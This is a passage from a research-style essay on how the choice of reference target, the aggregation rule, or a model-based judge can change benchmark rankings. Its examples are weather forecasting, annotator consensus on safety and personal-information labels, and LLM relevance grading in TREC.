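Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, who wrote the paper with the swapped grid spacings, studied this problem for record heat over land worldwide in 2022. They compared the European centre's physics-based model with two AI models from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. Each system produces at least 50 forecasts for the same moment, and the share that predict a record serves as the probability of a record. A record is any temperature above the ERA5 maximum for 1979–2017 at that place, month and hour.

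ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but they share only 317,268, or 29% of the cases that appear in at least one dataset. Many of the others have a counterpart in the other dataset on a similar day or in a nearby grid cell. The datasets agree better on less extreme heat. HRES-fc0 matches 65% of the cases where ERA5 is above its 90th percentile, compared with 51% of ERA5's records. Much of the disagreement is in mountains and along coasts, where HRES-fc0 has many more hot extremes.

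Wessel and colleagues scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based model by 24% and WeatherGen by 21% when scored against HRES-fc0, but the physics-based model beat both when scored against ERA5. This reversal depends on the hour, since the AI models also scored better against ERA5 twelve hours later, at 84 hours ahead. They also missed fewer ERA5 records altogether.

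Most of the AI models' deficit on ERA5 comes from records that exist only in HRES-fc0. Suppose an AI model gives such a record a probability of 60% and the physics-based model gives it 20%. If HRES-fc0 is the target, the record counts as having happened, and the squared-error penalty is 0.16 for the AI model and 0.64 for the physics-based model. If ERA5 is the target, the record counts as not having happened, and the penalties are 0.36 and 0.04.

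Both AI models had learned from HRES-fc0. The ERA5-trained version of GenCast showed the opposite pattern, ranking clearly first when scored against ERA5 and last when scored against HRES-fc0. A model's ranking seems to depend less on whether it uses AI or physics than on which dataset it learned to reproduce.

The best evidence for this comes from the physics-based model. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction that adjusts its forecasts to fit past data. When they fitted the correction to HRES-fc0 and scored all temperature forecasts against HRES-fc0, it improved the model's three-day forecasts by 14%, less than either AI model's advantage. The same correction brought no improvement when they scored the forecasts against ERA5. When they fitted the correction to ERA5 instead, the physics-based model beat both AI models against ERA5.

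Rain forecasts have the same problem. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model with two rainfall outputs. One was trained on IMERG, NASA's satellite-based estimate, and the other on Google's own estimate, which builds on radar measurements from space. The IMERG-trained output does better against IMERG and worse against ground-based radar in the United States. The two do about equally well against rain gauges. Because both outputs belong to the same model, the difference between them must come mostly from their training targets.

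### Stations and corrected scores

Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable dataset because of its finer grid, newer model and additional observations. They also tested the forecasts against temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations and defined records by each station's own history. On the Brier score for records, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based model by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen beat it by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records were higher than every forecast from the AI models, while 62–63% were higher than every forecast from the physics-based model.

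The station comparison is the paper's strongest evidence that the AI models really are better, because neither trained directly on the station data. But the stations aren't fully independent, since their readings feed into both ERA5 and HRES-fc0. The 10% lead at 72 hours is also much smaller than the 24% lead when the forecasts are scored against HRES-fc0. Part of that drop would occur for any pair of systems, because a thermometer measures one spot and a forecast describes a whole grid cell. Part of it may occur because the AI models lose the advantage of being scored against a target they trained on.

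Another approach is to keep the imperfect target and correct the score for its errors. Let $r_0$ be the chance that the target shows a record when none occurred, and $r_1$ the chance that it shows none when one did. For a forecast probability $f$ and a target value $y$ of 0 or 1, Ferro's observation-error-corrected Brier score is

$$(f-y)^2 + \frac{r_y\,\big[(f-y)^2 - (f-(1-y))^2\big]}{1-r_0-r_1}.$$

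The added term compares the ordinary penalty with the one the forecast would have received for the opposite outcome. Suppose the target misses 40% of real records and wrongly shows one in 1% of other cases. A forecast of 60% then receives a penalty of 0.024 if the target shows a record and 0.363 if it doesn't. When a record really happened, the target shows it 60% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.024 + 0.4 × 0.363, or 0.16, the same as the forecast would have received against the truth.

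The formula assumes that the target's errors are unrelated to the forecast once the truth is known, so it fails when the two share errors. Wessel and colleagues therefore used an extended version in which the error rates depend on the forecast probability. This removes the bias, but the score is no longer "proper", meaning a forecaster could improve it by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

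They estimated the error rates from the disagreements between the two datasets, treating each in turn as the truth. The corrected scores put the AI models ahead both times. However, one of these corrections estimates how the forecasts would score against ERA5, and the actual ERA5 score puts the physics-based model ahead at the highest thresholds. The correction therefore doesn't recover a known answer for the most extreme heat, and I would give it much less weight than the station results. The paper also warns that the corrected score is merely a diagnostic where $1-r_0-r_1$ is below 0.05, as it is at the highest thresholds.

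### The same target with a different metric

The rankings of weather models also change when the target stays the same and only the metric changes. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. They scored single forecasts of heat, cold and wind records in 2022 against the operational analysis.

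One metric averaged the squared error over only the cases where a record occurred, and HRES generally ranked first on it. A second metric also counted false alarms, and on that one HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. Suppose the old record is 40°C. If a model forecasts 39°C and the temperature reaches 41°C, the penalty is 4 under the first metric and 1 under the second. If it forecasts 41°C and the temperature reaches only 39°C, the first metric excludes the case and the second gives a penalty of 3.

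HRES predicts records more often than the AI models do. It missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it predicted didn't happen. Aurora missed 73%, but only 29% of its predictions were false alarms. A metric that ignores false alarms therefore favours HRES, and one that penalises them three times as heavily as misses favours Aurora. When Biegert and colleagues separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were, they found the models about equally informative.

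When a study changes both the target and the metric, readers can't tell which change affected the ranking. This may explain some of the conflicting claims about AI models and extreme weather. Biegert and colleagues held the target fixed, but they acknowledge that the operational analysis arguably favours HRES slightly, because the two are closely connected.

### Choosing a better target

Brachmann and colleagues call the problem fundamental and think it can be limited but not solved. The most informative way to limit it is to publish several targets and report the scores on each. For example, the version of DSAC* that uses only colour images never came first on 7Scenes but did well on every target, which could make it a safer choice than a method that excels on one. Producing a second target takes work and may not always be possible. On a similar benchmark, 12Scenes, structure-from-motion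 failed on two scenes because it merged different parts of the building that looked alike. Agreement between two targets is also weak evidence if they share errors, as ERA5 and HRES-fc0 may, since both rely on versions of the same physics-based model.

Researchers can also compare only methods that resemble the reference algorithm to a similar degree. This is fairer, but they then cannot answer questions such as whether depth data helps. The grouping is also imprecise. Active Search gained more from the structure-from-motion target than other methods in its group because it shares that algorithm's visual features as well as its type of error.

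A coarser threshold makes small errors in the target irrelevant. On 12Scenes, all the methods do so well at 5 cm that the choice of target hardly matters, but the benchmark then can't be used to rank them. On 7Scenes, the same threshold is too fine. Choosing a sensible threshold requires an estimate of the target's uncertainty. *Benchmarking Egocentric Visual-Inertial SLAM at City Scale* (2025) provides one for a benchmark recorded with wearable cameras. The median uncertainty of the benchmark's computed positions is 20 cm, so differences of a few centimetres mean little. But the reference algorithm calculated that figure itself, so it may not reflect errors the algorithm makes consistently.

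Independent measurements address the cause more directly. The city-scale benchmark also has control points measured by surveyors, which are more accurate than the computed positions. *Princeton365* (2025) records two views at once and gives the systems under test only one. An algorithm still computes the target, but it uses calibration boards shown in the other view. For WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues withheld 5% of weather stations from training and used them for testing.

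Measurements of this kind don't exist for everything worth evaluating. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasts get the physical structure of extreme weather right, such as the way winds carry moisture into a storm. This requires complete three-dimensional data, which separate observations can't supply, so the benchmark scores six AI models and the American physics-based model GFS against ERA5. The AI models also start from ERA5, while GFS starts from its own analysis.

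Many weather researchers handle such a mismatch by scoring each model against the dataset it was trained on or starts its forecasts from. This avoids penalising a model for differences between datasets, but it gives every model a target that favours it. When Wang and colleagues tried this for GFS as a check, the overall GFS score rose from 26.8 to 30.3 out of 100. The AI models scored between 35.5 and 46.0 against ERA5, so GFS closed about 40% of the gap to the weakest of them but still ranked last.

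## Is the consensus of human annotators a neutral target?

For many language tasks, people can label the items without an algorithm like those that produce camera positions and weather analyses. But annotators often disagree, so the benchmark needs an aggregation rule to turn their answers into one label per item. Like a smoothing algorithm, this rule can favour some systems over others.

### Common aggregation rules

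Under majority vote, each item gets the label that most annotators chose. Panels are usually small. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) puts the normal number at three to five people per conversation.

Adjudication saves some of that work. Two people label each item, and a third decides only where they differ. On a yes-or-no question this gives the same result as a vote of three, provided the third person judges independently. If the answer is more complicated, such as an outline drawn around a tumour, the adjudicator may choose one of the two answers or make a new one.

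Dawid and Skene's model, from 1979, allows for annotators who differ in reliability. For each annotator $r$ it estimates $\pi_r[c,o]$, the probability that they answer $o$ when the correct label is $c$. If $\mu_c$ is the overall frequency of label $c$, and $y_{ir}$ is the answer that annotator $r$ gave for item $i$, the probability that the item's correct label is $c$ is

$$\frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c,y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r[c',y_{ir}]}.$$

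Suppose half of all items are harmful, one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first calls an item harmful and the other two call it safe. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the item is harmful, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is safe. The model therefore gives an 80% probability that the item is harmful, and labels it harmful even though most of the annotators called it safe.

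Dawid and Skene's model can be fitted without knowing the correct labels. It usually starts from the majority vote, estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their answers with those provisional labels, and uses the error rates to revise the labels. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize. An annotator's "reliability" is therefore largely their agreement with the other annotators. If two people on a panel of five consistently hold a minority view, the model will tend to treat their view as error and give it less weight. The model also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), whose *STABLEVAL* builds on the model, warn that this assumption may fail when annotators share a bias.

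### What a vote discards

If 40% of people find an item harmful, a random panel of three labels it harmful 35% of the time and a panel of five does so 32% of the time. A very large panel never does. For a panel of three, an item that a share $s$ of people find harmful gets that label with probability

$$3s^2 - 2s^3.$$

This is below $s$ when $s$ is less than a half and above $s$ when $s$ is more than a half, so the vote overstates the share of whichever view is more common.

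Labeling outputs by majority vote can reverse a ranking. Suppose 40% of people object to each output from system A. Everyone objects to 10% of system B's outputs, and nobody objects to the rest. On average, 40% of people object to an output from A and 10% to one from B. A panel of three would label 35% of A's outputs harmful and 10% of B's, which preserves the order. A panel of 101 would label only about 2% of A's outputs harmful, so A would look much safer than B. Adding annotators makes the labels more repeatable, but in this case it also makes them a worse guide to how many people object.

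An evaluator who only wants the average share of people who object can ask one randomly chosen person per item instead of a panel. This gives an unbiased estimate, and the noise averages out over many items. Panels are useful when each item needs its own reliable verdict.

### A default that favoured one annotator

Most datasets keep only the merged labels, so outsiders can't tell what the aggregation rule did. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), who work for the data company Centific, had access to a complete record. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, they studied a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and telephone numbers, in customer-service texts. It has 24,939 prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic.

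Two annotators marked nearly every prompt independently. The design called for a third pass to settle disagreements, but in practice the third pass skipped 15–35% of them. In 98.7% of those unadjudicated disagreements, the pipeline simply kept the first annotator's answer. No released description of the benchmark mentioned this default, which affected 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones. Where the third pass did cover a disagreement, the final label matched the second annotator slightly more often than the first, so the tilt towards the first annotator came entirely from the default. ("First" and "second" refer to positions in the record, which doesn't identify the people.)

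Experts had also re-annotated a sample of the prompts from scratch. This left 2,628 prompts with two possible targets, the delivered labels and the experts' labels, and made a reference swap possible. Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated the two annotators' answers as the outputs of two systems and scored both against each target. The metric was

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_1+n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of passages marked in the output and the target, and $m$ is the number of marks that match exactly in start, end and type. The table gives the results out of 100.

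| | Delivered target | Expert target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Second annotator | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| First annotator's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

The first annotator's lead disappeared, leaving a tie. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the lead is 1.97 to 3.87 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both scores fell because the delivered target was partly a copy of both annotators' answers. It was identical to at least one annotator's answer on 94.9% of the audited prompts. The copying was uneven, with the delivered labels exactly matching the first annotator on 83.4% of prompts and the second on 76.1%. The expert labels matched each of them on 70.5%. Any benchmark maker who keeps the individual annotations can run this check in a few minutes.

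The two annotators mostly disagreed about where a piece of information begins and ends, such as whether a name includes the title or a telephone number includes the country code. When they marked the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type 96.7% of the time. Defaulting to the first annotator therefore mostly meant picking one of two conventions, neither clearly wrong, and a system that happened to follow that annotator's convention would score higher on the benchmark.

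In Hindi, the choice of target affected the comparison between the two annotators. The first led by 3.97 points against the delivered target but trailed by 1.30 against the experts. This 5.27-point change is statistically significant. The second annotator's 1.30-point lead is not, since its interval runs from 4.39 points in the second annotator's favour to 1.55 in the first's, so we can't conclude that the second annotator was better.

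The biggest limitation is that the "systems" were human annotation passes. A benchmark doesn't normally copy a tested model's answers into its own target, so the effect on real models could be much smaller. A model could still benefit if it shared the first annotator's conventions, perhaps from training on data that the same pipeline produced. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to exclude copying by analyzing only the 135 prompts where the delivered label matched neither annotator. There the first annotator trailed by 0.09 points, with an interval of about 4.5 points either way, so the check was inconclusive. The study also covers only one pipeline, and client contracts prevent the team from releasing the texts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

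### A reference-sensitivity band

Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish a reference-sensitivity band beside each score, to show how far the score can move when only the target changes. They take the largest shift across all six languages combined, the first annotator's 4.95 points, and use the top of its confidence interval, 6.3 points, as the band. Because copying inflated that shift, they also report a band of 3.4 points based on the second annotator. Both bands are larger than the first annotator's original lead of 2.83 points. They describe the band as a summary of what they observed and caution against using it as a significance test, because they picked the largest shift after seeing the results.

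The band is a useful warning about score levels, but the change in the lead matters more for rankings. In Swedish, the first annotator's score fell by 0.78 points under the expert target and the second's rose by 2.75, so the lead shrank by 3.53 points. That change was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend publishing the change in the lead as well.

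Both targets may be biased in the same direction, so a narrow band doesn't prove that a target is neutral. The Swedish expert labels also matched the first annotator more often than the second, by 5.3 percentage points, which may be why the first annotator's score hardly changed.

### Different observers, different rankings

Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, tested image segmentation algorithms, which outline objects or regions in a picture. They scored four algorithms on each of four tasks, using as targets each annotator's markings and several merged versions of them.

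In one task studied by Lampert and colleagues, 13 people marked fissures in an aerial photograph of a landslide. All 13 agreed on only 0.7% of the pixels that at least one of them had marked. When algorithms were scored against each person's markings separately, the same algorithm always came first, but second place split nine to four between two others. Scoring against a simple majority vote gave the same ranking as the nine. When the target required 75% of annotators to agree on a pixel, a different algorithm came first. A consensus target can therefore produce a ranking that isn't a compromise between the annotators' rankings.

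This can happen because a strict vote changes which features count. People tend to agree on the obvious ones, such as dark fissures against light ground, and the algorithms find those easily too. The vote removes the harder cases, so scores go up, and an algorithm that is good at obvious features gains most. Lampert and colleagues conclude that voted targets overstate performance. They suggest scoring against two targets, one with everything any annotator marked and one with only what most of them marked, to get rough lower and upper limits on performance. If two algorithms' ranges overlap, their ranking is uncertain.

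They also tested STAPLE, a method for medical images that works on the same principle as Dawid and Skene's model. Its scores were close to the average over individual annotators when they broadly agreed, but it became less dependable when annotators were few or differed widely.

The choice of target didn't always matter. For landslides in satellite images, five annotators largely agreed and every target gave the same ranking. Each of the other three tasks produced three different rankings, although first place usually stayed the same. One detector of blood vessels in the eye came second, third or last, depending on the target.

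Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Is the winner really the best?*, found similar instability in competitions for medical image analysis. For the 2015 segmentation tasks that had labels from several observers, they compared the rankings produced by each pair of observers' labels. With a metric based on how much two regions overlap, the rankings differed for 2 of the 13 pairs. With the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between two outlines, they differed for 6 pairs, and with a version that ignores the most extreme 5% of gaps, for 8. In the worst case under the Hausdorff distance, Kendall's tau was −0.02, so the two observers' rankings were essentially unrelated.

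These percentages are a poor guide to how often rankings change in general, because 10 of the 13 pairs come from one task with five observers. The difference between the metrics is more informative. Lampert and colleagues note that annotators disagree mostly along object borders, and the Hausdorff distance depends entirely on borders.

Maier-Hein and colleagues also reviewed how the organizers of 150 competitions documented their methods. For 45% of the tasks with several annotators, the organizers did not report how they merged the annotations. Readers of those results could not have noticed a default like the one in the personal-information benchmark.

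### Safety labels

Disagreement among annotators is harder to dismiss as error when they judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful than when they judge whether a fissure is present. Harm depends partly on who reads the reply, but the presence of a fissure doesn't depend on what the annotators think.

The DICES dataset records this disagreement in unusual detail. It includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged every conversation, and the researchers then excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label.

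The expert label differed from the majority label of the remaining 104 raters on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The unsafe rate for the same chatbot replies is therefore 26 percentage points higher if the experts define the target. Attack success rates and other rates of harmful output also depend on whose labels define the target.

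The difference may come partly from expertise, since these experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, and partly from the majority vote. With 104 raters, a conversation that 40% of people find unsafe will almost always be labelled safe. A third of the individual ratings were "unsafe", and the majority label hides many of them.

Other research also finds that people often disagree about harmful text. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a 2021 study of online comments, people disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites a finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowdworkers about hate speech. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that the group a comment targets may be a small part of the annotator pool, so a vote can overrule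 the people best placed to say whether the comment is offensive. They also cite evidence that merged labels are closer to the opinions of White annotators than to those of Black annotators, who are underrepresented in typical pools.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured how much merging annotators' labels into one can inflate a classifier's score. They estimated how consistently each annotator would answer the same question, used that to separate stable opinions from noise, and compared the classifier's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion. On one task, detecting toxic comments, this reduced the score from 0.95 to 0.73. This score is the chance that the classifier rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

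A better classifier couldn't recover all of that loss. If 40% of people consistently consider a comment toxic and the rest don't, no single verdict can agree with more than 60% of people. The lower score is a good estimate of how often individual users will disagree with the system, but it penalizes the classifier for disagreements that no classifier could resolve.

One person may also find more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a form forces such a person to pick one. Suppose most people think a sarcastic comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic, and choose "not toxic" when they have to decide. A judge model that understands the comment the same way but chooses "toxic" would be marked wrong. The label would reflect how people break ties, but the evaluation would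 treat it as their judgement about the comment.

Evaluators use human labels to choose judge models and correct their scores, so how those labels are collected matters. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected when raters could mark every answer they found reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option so that raters can express uncertainty with a single answer. They also simulated decisions to allow or block an output, and found that using one rating per item gave a different decision on 30% of items than using the whole population's ratings.

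### Error or information?

Dawid and Skene's model, STAPLE and adjudication all treat disagreement as error to remove, and some of it clearly is. The DICES team had good reason to exclude raters who gave every conversation the same label. Experts can be unreliable too, as they were in Hardy's study of classroom teaching. The human ratings in that study also showed racial biases, which a target that keeps every opinion would preserve.

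Bonagiri and colleagues take a middle position. STABLEVAL uses Dawid and Skene's estimates but doesn't round them to a single label, so the item in the earlier example would count as 0.8 harmful instead of fully harmful. They tested it on human judgements of six models' answers to MT-Bench, where annotators were unanimous on only 17% of answers. The models' scores differed from their majority-vote scores by up to 0.144 on a scale from 0 to 1, but no model changed rank. The ranking also varied less than under majority vote when they left out randomly chosen annotators.

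The advantage depends on the data. On two datasets where annotators agreed more, every method ranked two systems in the same order. On a very small set of medical summaries with two annotators, STABLEVAL's ranking was less stable than majority vote's. Majority vote also did well in simulations, ranking pairs of systems correctly at least 98.8% of the time even when 40% of annotators were adversarial. But, like the random label flips in *XL-SafetyBench*, the simulated errors didn't favour any particular system.

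A more basic choice, how to score ties, changed the order of the top two models on MT-Bench. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.847 to 0.840 when a tie earned half a point, but trailed by 0.930 to 0.939 when a tie counted as a win. Both gaps are too small to separate the models, but a leaderboard would still rank one above the other.

STABLEVAL keeps uncertainty about the correct label, but it still assumes that each item has one. The opposing view is that for some questions the correct answer is the distribution of opinions. If an evaluation is meant to measure how many people a chatbot would offend, deleting the minority's answers makes the target less accurate. This view seems right for offensiveness, though not for every task. A written rule about titles and country codes would settle most disagreements about personal information, and a visit to the landslide could settle many about fissures.

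It is often hard to tell which kind of disagreement a dataset contains. Checking whether annotators are consistent, as Gordon and colleagues do, identifies careless answers, but a person can be consistently mistaken or prejudiced. Aroyo and colleagues had more than a hundred ratings per conversation and still say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

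Developers who keep the disagreement must still decide whose opinions to include. The DICES team aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity, so the average of their ratings doesn't represent the American public. *Jury Learning* proposes that developers make this choice explicit by specifying which groups should decide and in what proportions. A model then predicts how people from those groups would label each item. Fleisig and colleagues similarly train a model to predict the ratings of the group that a comment targets. These methods can give weight to people whom a vote would overrule. But if a benchmark used the predictions as labels, its target would again be a model's output.

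## What happens when a model writes the questions or the correct answers?

Benchmark makers were labelling test data with software long before language models, because experts' time is expensive. An early example is the CALBC corpus of biomedical abstracts, whose silver labels come from four text-mining programs. Rebholz-Schuhmann and colleagues invited other teams to annotate the same abstracts and scored their annotations against the silver labels. Some of the twelve teams used existing programs, while others trained programs on the silver labels. The two best results overall came from programs trained on those labels.

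The scores can't show whether those two programs were better at finding genes and diseases or just better at copying the programs that produced the labels. When the organisers merged the participants' output into a second version of the corpus, they left out any program that had trained on the first version. The participants scored higher on the second version, as expected, because their own output had helped to make it.

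The chest X-ray dataset ChestX-ray14 has silver labels of another kind. The US National Institutes of Health released it in 2017, with 112,120 images labeled for 14 conditions. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, not from the images. For *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2020) checked several hundred images by eye. The share of positive labels that the images supported was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation stated. The documented figures came from comparing the software's labels with the reports, so they measured how well the software read text. One radiologist's reading is also open to dispute, but errors on this scale matter because models tested on ChestX-ray14 were usually trained on its labels too and could learn the software's misreadings.

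### From relevance judgments to a ranking

The fullest debate about model-made labels is in search evaluation. Much of it concerns TREC, the competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1991. Each system returns a ranked list of documents or passages for every query. The organisers pool the top results from all the lists, and an assessor grades each pooled result for relevance, often from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Anything outside the pool counts as irrelevant. Soboroff, who works at the institute, says the grading usually takes six contractors two to four weeks.

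A common metric, NDCG, rewards a system for putting the best passages first. If $g_i$ is the grade of the passage in position $i$, the system's total for a query is

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

and NDCG divides this by the total for the best possible order. Averaging over all queries gives the system's score, and the scores give the ranking.

Suppose system X returns three passages with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order, and system Y returns the same passages in the order 3, 2, 0. X's total is 4 and Y's is 4.26, the highest possible for these passages. Dividing each total by 4.26 gives X a score of 0.94 and Y a score of 1. If a lenient judge gives the irrelevant passage a 2 instead of a 0, both systems score 1.

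Human assessors also disagree about how to grade the same passage. According to Soboroff, Voorhees showed in 1998 that these disagreements hardly affected the ranking of systems in TREC. The case for model-made judgments starts from the same observation. Individual labels can be wrong without much effect on the ranking, as long as the errors average out over many queries and don't favour particular systems.

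### Can a model replace the assessors?

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) compared fully manual relevance grading with three procedures that used a language model, on 75 systems in a live TREC competition. When Umbrela, the model-based grader, did all the grading, the resulting ranking of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the manual ranking. Having people help Umbrela didn't increase the agreement, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that its judgments could replace fully manual ones. One of the paper's co-authors is Soboroff, who argued against model-made relevance judgments the same year.

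*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) describes similar agreement in earlier methods. Their system rankings regularly reach a tau above 0.9 with rankings based on human labels, even though their individual labels have a kappa of only 0.40 with the human ones. This is good evidence that a judge can misgrade many passages and still rank a varied group of systems roughly correctly.

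Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined which systems accounted for the agreement. Some of the 75 systems were so weak that any grader would have ranked them near the bottom. Without the 15 weakest, tau was about 0.84. Among the 20 systems that the human assessors ranked highest, it was 0.51, so Umbrela's ranking reversed the assessors' order for roughly one pair in four. The system that Umbrela ranked first came fifth in the assessors' ranking, and the assessors' top system came sixth in Umbrela's.

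Part of that drop would occur with any second grader, because the best systems are close together and small differences in labels can reorder them. The human ranking is also noisy, since people judged only 27 of the 301 queries. A fairer test would compare 0.51 with the agreement between two human panels on the same 20 systems. Clarke and Dietz don't give that figure, so their result doesn't prove that Umbrela is worse than a second human panel. But 0.89 is still the wrong number to cite when someone uses Umbrela to argue that a new system beats the best existing one.

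### A judge that is also a good search engine

Clarke and Dietz have stronger evidence from two entries their own team submitted to the competition. One was designed to exploit automatic grading. To build it, the team pooled the top 20 results from 15 preliminary rankings, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the pool and compare the best passages in pairs. This entry ranked 5th when Umbrela did the grading and 28th when human assessors did. The team's prompt was different from Umbrela's, so a competitor doesn't need to know the exact grader to benefit.

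The other entry reordered the organisers' baseline ranking using a language model's relevance grades. This raised the baseline from 7th place to 3rd under Umbrela's grades and from 9th to 4th under the human assessors' grades, so the reordering improved the search results for people as well.

To simulate what would happen if everyone did this, Clarke and Dietz ran the experiment described earlier, in which Umbrela reordered and scored every system's results. The results improved by human standards, but Umbrela's ranking of the systems agreed less with the human ranking.

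| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, results reordered by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered systems, tau was −0.40, so Umbrela and the assessors disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. Five systems are too few to show that Umbrela is worse than chance. The larger change is in the top 60, and some of it happens because Umbrela makes the systems more alike and therefore harder to rank, even for people.

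The simulation suggests that a judge model that has agreed with people in the past can stop doing so. Umbrela agreed well with assessors when few systems used anything like it. Developers have good reason to adopt it because it improves search results, but each one who does makes it less useful for telling systems apart.

Soboroff thinks this is unavoidable, because grading a document for relevance and retrieving it are the same task. If a model were the best available judge of relevance, developers would use it as the search engine. Another system could not then outscore the judge by being better. Soboroff acknowledges that language models were still too slow and expensive to use as search engines in 2024, but considers that an engineering problem.

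The cost of running the judge may matter more than Soboroff allows. Human judgments are useful as a target partly because a human assessor is too slow to serve as a search engine. An expensive model could be useful for the same reason, at least for a while, if live systems had to answer in under a second and the judge could take a minute over each passage. But this difference in speed wouldn't protect a competition like TREC, where participants prepare their results in advance and can afford to run a model like the judge, as Clarke and Dietz's team could with GPT-4o.

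Giving the judge extra information is a more dependable way to keep it better than the systems it evaluates. Soboroff's example is a 2007 method that trained a classifier on some human judgments for a set of queries, then used it to label the remaining documents for the same queries. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes another example, in which engineers at Microsoft's search engine Bing collected feedback from real searchers and chose the model prompt whose labels best matched that feedback. The chosen prompt's labels were more accurate than those from outside human labellers, and Microsoft still regularly checks them against trained assessors.

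### Do model judges favour model-based rankers?

Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested whether judge models favour search systems that use language models. They took queries from two TREC competitions, retrieved 100 passages for each with the word-matching formula BM25, and reordered the passages with seven rankers based on language models. They also built six "oracle" rankings from the human labels. The perfect oracle ordered the passages exactly by human grade, and the others had deliberate mistakes, such as swapping the best and worst passages. Google's Gemini models then served as judges. The table gives NDCG scores for the 2019 queries.

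| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle with best and worst passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The perfect oracle scored far higher than every model-based ranker with human labels, but all seven model-based rankers beat all six oracles when the labels came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Balog and colleagues call this a significant bias towards rankers based on language models.

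The reversal is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. An oracle copies the human labels, so it necessarily gets the best possible score when graded against them. It also copies every error in them. If an assessor marked a useless passage as relevant by mistake, the perfect oracle puts that passage near the top. Any independent judge, including another person, would therefore give the oracles a lower score. The experiment shows that Gemini and the assessors often disagree about relevance, but not which of them was right about the disputed passages.

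BM25 makes a better comparison because it copies neither the assessors nor Gemini. The Gemini-based ranker led BM25 by 0.241 with human labels and by 0.235 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's. On the 2020 queries, the leads were 0.216 and 0.214. Gemini's labels raised both systems' scores by about 0.2 but barely changed the gap, so this comparison shows no sign that the judge favoured the ranker for using a language model.

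Among the model-based rankers, there is some sign that Gemini 1.5 Pro favored the one based on Gemini. It placed that ranker first in both years, with a statistically significant lead over a ranker based on Google's older FLAN-UL2. With human labels, the two didn't differ significantly, and the Gemini-based ranker came third of the seven on the 2020 queries.

The experiment also shows how much a validation result depends on the choice of systems, even when the judge's labels stay the same. On the 2019 queries, the tau between Gemini 1.5 Pro's ranking and the human ranking was 0.60 when Balog and colleagues included only the oracles, and 0.08 when they included every system. On the 2020 queries, the figures were 0.87 and 0.14.

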